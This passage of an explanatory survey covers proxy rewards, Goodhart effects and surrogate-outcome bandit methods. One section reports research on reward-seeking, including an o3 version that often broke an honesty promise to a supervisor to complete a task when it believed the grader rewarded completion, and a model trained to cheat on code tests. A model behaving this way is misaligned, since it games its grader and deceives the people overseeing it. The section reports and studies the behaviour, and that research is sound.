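To represent training, Wahi reweights all five answers freely with a KL penalty. Selection is best-of-n with up to 4,096 candidates. To represent prompting, he can shift the probabilities in only one fixed direction, towards d and e or towards a, and only by a limited amount. These are the average true rewards:

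| Method | Proxy A: highest | Proxy A: at the strongest setting | Proxy B: at the strongest setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| Selection | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Prompting | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.04 |

With proxy A, selection works best with eight candidates and does worse than the base policy with 87 or more. The limit on prompting prevents it from concentrating on the rare bad answers. With proxy B, the limit gives no protection because the bad answer is already common and a small shift makes it dominant.

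Under the base policy, the correlation with the true reward, calculated from the first table, is +0.93 for proxy A and −0.43 for proxy B. As the covariance rule predicts from these correlations, training on A initially raises the true reward, while training on B lowers it immediately. The +0.93 correlation cannot be used to predict that A's errors will eventually cause further training to lower the true reward.

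The calculation refutes any general ranking of the methods by safety. Safety depends on whether a method can easily reach the answers that the proxy overrates. The calculation cannot show which method is safest in practice, since the result for prompting depends on the direction and limit that Wahi chose.

Limiting how much a model's behaviour changes gives a firmer guarantee than limiting the size of the edits that change it. Wahi notes that if the gap between proxy and true reward varies by at most W across all answers, the average gap can change by at most W·√(KL/2), where KL is the KL divergence between the new policy and the base policy. With W = 0.2 and a KL divergence of 0.5 nats, the proxy can gain at most 0.1 more than the true reward. The bound holds whether the change comes from new weights, selection among answers or a new prompt, but a developer has to measure the KL divergence.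 Counting the words changed in a prompt is not enough, because one new line can alter every answer.

### Exploiting an error and aiming at the score

Describing all these systems as trying to please their graders combines two claims. The first is that the outputs exploit an error in the proxy, which researchers can establish just by showing that the score has risen without a matching rise in the true outcome. The second is that the model represents the grader and chooses its actions according to what it believes the grader will reward.

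Optimising against an imperfect grader can worsen a language model's answers even if the model doesn't aim at the score. In best-of-n selection, the model generates candidates without access to their scores, and a developer picks the highest-scoring one without changing the model. Training can likewise reinforce long legal answers even if the model has no information that their words are being counted. Conversely, a model that aims at the score may give good answers as long as its grader judges them correctly.

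A model that has merely acquired a habit of writing long answers will keep it after the grader changes, until further training removes it, whereas a model that aims at the score may change its behaviour as soon as it believes there is a different grader or no grader. Its good test results would then be weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested the second claim in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its beliefs about the grader guide its behaviour. They train two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards completing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other, these preferences are swapped. If the copies then behave differently in the way their beliefs about the grader imply, the model is following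 the grader's preferences over the leadership's.

The researchers trained the model on documents instead of stating the grader's preferences in the prompt. This is meant to avoid two problems. A capable model may not believe such a statement, or it may recognise the statement as a test and give the answer that the testers want.

They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. In one test, the model has promised a supervisor to be honest and can complete a coding task only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often it did so:

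| Version | Believes the grader rewards task completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late version followed the grader in both cases, even when that went against the stated wishes of OpenAI's leadership. Its written reasoning often made the choice explicit.

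Højmark and colleagues used a set of 14 coding tests in which the documents concerned harmless matters of style, such as quotation marks. The tendency to side with the grader rose on average during training. Behaviour changed comparatively little when the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and developers. This difference is good evidence against the possibility that later versions simply learn more from the documents, whoever they are about. The strength of the trend varied between tests, though, and all these versions come from a single training run.

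Another experiment compared OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b with a version trained to cheat on tests of its code. Beliefs about the grader shifted the original model's behaviour by 33 percentage points on average, and the cheating version's by 86. Learning to exploit errors may therefore also teach a model to attend to its grader. The method does not show whether such a model values a high score for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding further changes to its weights.

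The result may not generalise to all reinforcement learning. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (December 2026), vigji tried to replicate it with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers had published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find the effect. Olmo 3 and o3 were trained differently, so this does not refute the finding for o3, but it does suggest that reward-seeking depends on the details of training.

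### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

The variety of tasks may affect which strategies training reinforces. Suppose a training run consists of 1,000 episodes. If they all use the same task, training can reinforce a trick specific to that task in every episode. If they are split equally among 100 tasks, training can reinforce each such trick in at most ten episodes. But it can still reinforce a strategy that works on every task, such as working out what the grader rewards, in all 1,000.

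*Physics of RL* studies this argument in a simple mathematical model. In that model, reward-seeking reasoning that starts out very rare still becomes dominant by the end of training if the training is varied enough. The rarer it is at first, the more variety this takes.

In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues propose a more general way to study such changes. Their framework, trait selection decomposition, describes quantitatively which training pressures make a model trait more or less common. They tested it on several models and training set-ups, and hope to use it to identify the pressures that make misaligned traits spread.

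The covariance rule applies to any trait as well as to the true outcome, so a trait that has a positive covariance with the reward initially becomes more common. A similar result in biology, the Price equation, describes how natural selection changes the frequency of genes. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses this equation to track traits that the reward does not target. Such a trait can spread just because it tends to occur in answers that score well, even if it contributes nothing to the score.

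Training on varied tasks should favour both reward-seeking and doing what the user wants, because both strategies work across many tasks. They earn the same reward unless the grader is wrong, in which case reward-seeking scores higher. Adding more tasks with the same kinds of grading errors could therefore strengthen reward-seeking, whereas correcting the errors would remove its advantage. Even perfect grading would not eliminate reward-seeking that a model had already learned, because that strategy would still earn full marks.

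## Learning when true outcomes are scarce or absent

Correcting a grader's errors requires true outcomes, which are often scarce. A marketplace, for example, may be able to trace purchases for only a small share of its users. Clicks can still help it choose between messages if it uses them to learn more from each purchase record instead of maximising clicks.

A learner that maximises clicks relies on how average clicks and average purchases vary together across messages (the between-option covariance). Using clicks to reduce noise relies instead on how clicks and purchases vary together within each message (the within-option covariance), which can be strongly positive even if messages with higher click rates have lower purchase rates.

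### Subtracting the predictable noise

In the running example, the price message brings an average of 100 clicks and 30 purchases per thousand sends, and the surprise message brings 200 clicks and 20 purchases. Suppose the marketplace knows the average clicks but not the average purchases. It sends the price message to a thousand users and gets 120 clicks and 35 purchases. That is 20 clicks above average, and 30% of the people who click on this message buy, so about six of the purchases were probably luck, and 29 is a better estimate of the average than 35. It sends the surprise message to another thousand users and gets 180 clicks and 18 purchases. That is 20 clicks below average, and 10% of the people who click on this message buy, so the better estimate is 20. The marketplace compares each group's clicks only with the average for the same message, so the surprise message's higher average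 clicks do not raise its estimate.

Statisticians call this adjustment a control variate. Ma, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Best-Arm Identification with Generative Proxy*, apply it to bandits. For a unit that receives option a, with proxy score P and true outcome Y, the adjusted outcome is

Y − β·(P − p(a)),

where p(a) is the option's average proxy score and β is a number the learner chooses. The term in brackets averages zero, so the adjusted outcome has the same average as Y whatever β is. If P and Y both have variance 1 within the option, and their correlation there is ρ, the variance of the adjusted outcome is

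1 + β² − 2ρβ = (β − ρ)² + 1 − ρ².

The variance is smallest when β = ρ, where it equals 1 − ρ². With a correlation of 0.9, the variance is 0.19, so the learner needs about a fifth as many true outcomes for the same precision. A correlation of −0.9 gives the same saving, while a correlation of 0.5 reduces the number of true outcomes needed by only a quarter.

In the earlier example of three options with a fixed bias, the correlation within each option is 1, so no noise remains. Given this correlation and the average proxy scores, a learner could calculate each option's exact true average from a single unit, even though the proxy ranks the options backwards.

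### A search with a reversed proxy

In practice, the learner has to estimate ρ from the same scarce outcomes it is meant to use sparingly. If it overestimates the correlation, it will overstate the precision of its estimates and may drop the best option too early. Inserting the estimated correlation into 1 − ρ² makes this likely, because the result is too low on average.

PROBE, the algorithm proposed by Ma and colleagues, avoids this by fitting a regression of outcome on proxy for each option and calculating a cautious upper limit on the variance that the proxy cannot explain. This limit determines how many units PROBE samples. In each round, it estimates every remaining option's true average, drops the options whose estimates are below the highest by more than a set margin, and halves the margin. The number of true outcomes it needs from an option is roughly proportional to (1 − ρ²)/Δ²,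 where Δ is the option's true gap. Establishing the upper limit initially takes a further 460 true outcomes per option with eight options, at most a 5% chance of a wrong answer, and the loosest setting in the experiments.

In one test of PROBE, average proxy scores ranked eight options in exactly the reverse of their true order. From the best option to the worst, the true average fell from 1.00 to 0.44 while the average proxy score rose from 0 to 1.75. PROBE kept its error rate below 5%. Once the correlation between proxy scores and true outcomes within each option reached about 0.4, it needed fewer true outcomes than a version that ignored the proxy. With a correlation of zero it needed more, because its initial overhead brought no benefit.

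Another test used records of car loan applications. A lender had to find out which of two pricing rules earned more, and the proxy was a model's prediction of the revenue from each applicant. These are the average numbers of applicants PROBE needed:

| Source of the proxy | Correlation with revenue under each rule | Applicants needed | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| No proxy | – | 105,200 | – |
| GPT-5.5, given examples in its prompt | 0.26 and 0.33 | 95,600 | 9% |
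| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned on past loans | 0.73 and 0.71 | 52,000 | 51% |
| TabPFN, a model for tabular data | 0.82 and 0.76 | 40,600 | 61% |

The reduction in applicants is close to what the formula predicts. For the fine-tuned model, for example, 1 − ρ² averages 0.49 over the two rules, and PROBE needed 49% as many applicants. However, a model fitted to past loans simulated the applicants' decisions, and the researchers had used the same model to design the better rule. The test therefore shows how quickly PROBE finds the better rule in a simulation, but gives no evidence that the rule would earn more from real borrowers.

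The method needs the proxy and the true outcome for the same units, so that a learner can estimate how the two vary together. It also needs a very accurate average proxy score for every option. This is easy to get if the proxy is a model's prediction, because the marketplace can compute predictions for millions of past users without sending them anything. It is harder with clicks, because the marketplace would have to send each message to many users whose purchases it does not trace. The average must also come from users like the current ones. If past users clicked on the price message 130 times per thousand sends and current users click 100 times, the adjusted estimate will be too high by 0.3 × 30 = 9 purchases per thousand, and recording more purchases will not remove this error.

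### Deciding when to pay for the true outcome

PROBE observes the true outcome every time it tries an option. Sometimes a learner can act far more often than it can afford to measure. A health app, for instance, can count its users' steps after every suggestion but can pay for only a few medical assessments. Lee and Kosorok (2026), in *The Surrogate Is Not the Reward*, study a learner that acts in T rounds and can buy only B true outcomes. Their algorithm, the Audited Surrogate Bandit, starts with a list of N candidate policies and equal weight on each. Every round has five steps:

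1. The learner sees the user's features and picks an option at random. An option's probability depends mainly on the total weight of the policies that recommend it for this user.
2. It calculates how much the outcome would help to distinguish the candidate policies, and sets a provisional probability of paying for the outcome in proportion. If all the policies recommend the same option, the outcome cannot distinguish them.
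3. It sees the surrogate and estimates how uncertain the true outcome still is. More uncertainty than usual for this user and option raises the probability of paying, and less lowers it.
4. It pays for the true outcome with that probability.
5. It calculates a corrected estimate of the outcome and gives more weight to the policies that the estimate favours.

The correction keeps the surrogate from biasing the result. Let h be the learner's prediction of the outcome after seeing the surrogate, c the probability of paying, and Q a variable that is 1 if the learner pays and 0 if it does not. The corrected estimate is

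h + (Q/c)·(Y − h).

Suppose the prediction is 0.3, the true outcome is 1, and the learner measures the true outcome with probability 0.2. The estimate is 0.3 + 0.7 / 0.2 = 3.8 if the learner measures the outcome and 0.3 if it does not. The average is 0.2 × 3.8 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 1, the true outcome. Dividing by the probability lets each measured case represent similar unmeasured ones. A bad prediction makes the estimates noisier but does not shift their average, so even a surrogate that ranks the options backwards does not bias the estimates towards the wrong policy.

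The same formula explains how the algorithm divides its budget. If w is an outcome's weight in the comparison of policies and τ is the typical size of its prediction error, measuring the outcome with probability c contributes w²τ²/c to the variance of the comparison. For a fixed average c, the total variance is smallest when c is proportional to w·τ, so if two outcomes have equal weight and one has twice the typical prediction error, it should be measured with twice the probability.

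With K options, Lee and Kosorok prove that regret relative to the best candidate policy is, with high probability and apart from further logarithmic factors, at most of the order

√(K·T·log N)·(1 + √(T/B)).

The square root in front is the usual bound for a learner that sees every true outcome. If B is much smaller than T, the bound on regret per round is roughly √(K·log N/B). Seeing four times as many true outcomes halves this bound, but adding rounds where the learner sees only the surrogate does not reduce it.

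They also prove that for any learner with this budget, there is a problem on which its expected regret is at least of order √(K·T·log N/log K)·√(T/B), or of order T if that is smaller. This lower bound makes the dependence on B unavoidable in the worst case. But the problems in the proof use a constant surrogate, so a learner with an informative surrogate may do much better.

A surrogate can be informative in this sense without indicating which option is better. In an example with two options, the surrogate is 1 with a small probability q in each round, whichever option the learner chooses. When the surrogate is 0, the true outcome is 1/2 under both options. When it is 1, the true outcome is 1 for the better option and 0 for the worse. A learner that sees the surrogate before deciding whether to pay for the true outcome can wait until the surrogate is 1, pay once, and know the better option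 from then on. Up to and including that round, it chooses by coin toss, which loses an average of q/2 per round. This takes at most 1/q rounds on average, so the learner's expected regret is at most 1/2.

If the learner must decide whether to observe the true outcome before seeing the surrogate, it wastes most of its budget on rounds where the outcome is 1/2. When each round is informative with probability q = 1/(2B), the chance that none of its B observations is informative is at least one half, and its worst-case expected regret is at least T/(8B). With a million rounds and a budget of 1,000, this lower bound is 125, half the expected regret of choosing at random in every round.

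In simulations with 100,000 rounds and a budget of 3,000, the full algorithm had lower regret than versions that ignored either the differences between policies or the remaining uncertainty. It also did better than spending the whole budget at the start. The gains were smaller on KuaiRec, a dataset from a video app, where the surrogate was whether a user watched for more than seven seconds and the true outcome was the share of the video watched. The surrogate helped most clearly when the budget covered 4% to 8% of the true outcomes. With the smallest budget, an initial phase of measuring everything used most of the budget, and with the largest budgets the learner saw enough true outcomes anyway.

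The KuaiRec test was also somewhat favourable to the method, because the researchers had fitted the prediction model on separate records that included true outcomes. The method assumes that a true outcome is available as soon as the learner requests it. A marketplace where purchases come weeks later would also need a way to handle the delay.

### Routing queries among language models

The proxy in both of these methods describes the option the learner chose, but a proxy can also supply guesses about the options it did not choose. *Correlation-Aware Contextual Bandits with Surrogate Rewards for LLM Routing* (Sridhar, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2026) considers a service that sends each query to one of K language models. The true reward is the accuracy of the answer minus a penalty for the model's cost, and the service observes it only for the model it used. A predictor trained on past results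 provides surrogate rewards for m other models.

The paper compares two ways of using these guesses. CABS-C trains one model on true and surrogate rewards together, after subtracting an estimate of each language model's bias. CABS-D runs CABS-C alongside a learner that uses only true rewards, and shifts weight towards whichever seems to be doing better.

The analysis assumes that a surrogate reward equals the expected true reward plus a fixed bias for each language model and random noise of at most ε. For queries described by d numbers, the regret bound for the pooled method is then of the order

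√(d·K·T/(m + 1)) + ε·K·√(T/(m + 1)),

leaving out logarithms. Without surrogates the bound is √(d·K·T). Surrogates for four additional models therefore reduce the main term by a factor of √5, or about 2.2, but if ε is large, the added term can outweigh the gain. The bound for the separate method is the smaller of the two. The table gives average rewards on two collections of queries for the versions that use linear models. LinUCB, which learns only from true rewards, serves as a comparison, and its version with full feedback sees every model's true reward:

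| Queries and weight on cost | LinUCB | Pooled | Separate | LinUCB, full feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPROUT, low | 0.758 | 0.723 | 0.772 | 0.796 |
| SPROUT, medium | 0.656 | 0.602 | 0.663 | 0.707 |
| SPROUT, high | 0.611 | 0.541 | 0.627 | 0.664 |
| RouterBench, low | 0.628 | 0.635 | 0.675 | 0.684 |
| RouterBench, medium | 0.544 | 0.531 | 0.582 | 0.602 |
| RouterBench, high | 0.508 | 0.496 | 0.547 | 0.566 |

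In five of the six rows, pooling did worse than ignoring the surrogates. Keeping the learners separate did better than LinUCB every time, though its lead over the best competing online method averaged only 0.8% on SPROUT and 2.3% on RouterBench.

The misalignment in the three-option example is a fixed bias for each option, so the theory covers some reversed proxies. It does not cover a predictor that overrates a language model on some queries and underrates it on others, and Sridhar and colleagues found that their own predictor's errors depended on the query. The fallback to true rewards may also be less reliable than the bound implies. As published, the separate method evaluates the learner that uses surrogates partly by the surrogate rewards, without removing their bias. If the predictor overrates a language model, a learner that favours this model may look better than it is.

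### Predicting a delayed outcome through the proxy

When true outcomes are merely late, a learner can use older cases to find out what the proxy implies. Impatient Bandits, the podcast method described earlier, does this with many days of listening data. Mann, Gowal and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from Delayed Outcomes via Proxies with Applications to Recommender Systems*, had proposed a simpler version. In their example, an online shop wants to predict whether a customer will finish an e-book within 90 days, and after one day it knows how far the customer has read. The forecast has two factors:

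chance of finishing this book = Σ (chance of finishing after progress z) × (chance of progress z with this book), summed over the possible amounts of progress z.

The shop can estimate within days how much progress readers make with a new book. Observing how progress relates to finishing takes 90 days, but the shop assumes that this relationship is the same for all books, so it can learn it from older ones.

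Factoring the forecast greatly reduces the effect of delay. Suppose there are N books and each outcome arrives D predictions late. If a forecaster ignores the proxy and the books come in the worst possible order, its regret grows roughly in proportion to D × N, because it has to wait for outcomes separately for every book. With the factored forecast, regret grows in proportion to D + N. For a thousand books and a delay of a thousand predictions, D × N is a million and D + N is two thousand, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

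The saving depends on the assumption, essentially Prentice's main criterion, that the book affects the chance of finishing only through early progress. The two messages violate this criterion because people who click on the price message are more likely to buy than people who click on the surprise message. If the marketplace has sent both equally often, one in six clickers bought. The factored forecast is then 1.7 purchases per hundred sends for the price message and 3.3 for the surprise message, although the true figures are 3 and 2. When a yes-or-no proxy is associated with better outcomes in the pooled records, the factored forecast always ranks the options as the proxy does, so it offers no protection against a reversal.

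Mann and colleagues therefore add a correction for each item, which the forecaster learns from the delayed outcomes as they arrive. They tested it on about 8,300 software projects on GitHub, using the number of updates in a project's first week as a proxy to predict whether it would have at least three updates in three weeks. When the test switched from quiet projects to busy ones, the factored forecasters with and without the correction both recovered about two and a half weeks sooner than one that ignored the proxy. But the link between proxy and outcome differed between quiet and busy projects, so the forecaster without the correction had a lasting error.

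Data from an online marketplace gave a similar result. Both factored forecasters did better than the direct one when new items arrived every day, but when the selection of items changed slowly, the direct forecaster beat the uncorrected factored one and matched the corrected one. In all these tests the forecaster eventually received the outcome of every case, so the tests do not show what happens when forecasts determine which items people see. A bandit that relied on an uncorrected forecast could stop showing an underrated item and never collect the outcomes that would correct the forecast.

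### When nobody sees the true outcome

If true outcomes never become available, none of these corrections is possible, and the chooser has only beliefs about what the proxy is worth. Stuart Armstrong (2019) argues in *When Goodharting is optimal* that maximising a proxy can then be the right choice.

In one example, a robot moves along a row of three squares. Its reward is either 1 point for every turn on the left square or 1 point for every turn on the right square. The robot assigns 50.1% probability to the left reward and 49.9% to the right one, and it will never find out more. Its best policy is to go left and stay there, which earns an expected 0.501 points per turn.

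Armstrong gives a reason to accept this policy, even though it seems wrong that such a small difference in probability should make the right square irrelevant. Someone who wanted only the right-hand reward would have agreed to the policy beforehand, without knowing which reward the robot would consider more likely, because moving back and forth wastes turns on the middle square. They would object only after learning that the odds were slightly against them.

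The same reasoning applies to the earlier example of two possible worlds that differ only in which message sells better. A marketplace that is 50.1% sure that the first message sells better should send it to everyone. It then expects to lose 0.00499 purchases per send, compared with 0.005 if it tosses a coin. But if the second message actually sells better, it loses 0.01 per send. Armstrong's conclusion depends on judging a policy by its expected result rather than its worst case.

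Maximising the likeliest reward and maximising the expected reward lead the robot to the same choice only because the two rewards conflict completely and are equally easy to obtain. Suppose another square gives 0.7 points under the left reward and 0.5 under the right. Its expected value is 0.60, so a robot that maximises the expected reward goes there, while one that considers only the likeliest reward still goes left. From this point on, Armstrong defends only maximising the expected reward, and he lists several conditions under which even that goes wrong.

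Suppose returns diminish, so that after n turns on a square, the next turn there is worth 1/(log n + 1). The thousandth turn on the left square is then worth only about an eighth of the first, and the robot should keep returning to both squares for as long as it runs, whatever the exact probabilities. Armstrong thinks people fear the effects of proxies partly because they know their own values also have diminishing returns. For example, twice as much friendship does not make up for a world without fun. A robot that treats such values as linear will settle on one and neglect the rest.

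Another condition is that the robot assigns the true goal a low probability. What people want is usually complicated, and many learning methods favour simple explanations, so they may give the true goal a lower probability than some crude substitute. In the extreme case, the true goal is not among the candidates. If a marketplace's candidate goals are only clicks and time spent, it will give no weight to purchases, however carefully it averages over them. Armstrong considers this the hardest problem to solve.

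The true goal may also be harder to achieve than the other candidates. A reward that can reach 1,000 points outweighs one that can reach only 1, even if it has just a 1% chance of being the true goal. Armstrong suggests putting all the candidate rewards on a common scale, which largely removes this problem but introduces small distortions.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, points out in a comment that the argument assumes the robot cannot learn anything about the true reward. If it can gather information, Shah writes, maximising the most likely or the expected reward is almost always worse. Armstrong agreed that things will go wrong if someone who could learn acts as though they couldn't.

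In the example of the two messages, suppose the marketplace can trace purchases after all and sends each message to 5,000 users before it decides. Because it was almost undecided at the start, this trial reduces its expected sales by only 0.1 purchases compared with sending everyone the first message. Afterwards, the chance that it picks the worse message is less than one in a thousand. Over the next million sends, it expects to lose about 7 purchases, compared with 4,990 if it had acted on its initial belief.

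A trial of this kind needs an observation with a known connection to the true outcome. If the marketplace asked users whether they liked the message, their answers would only be another proxy.
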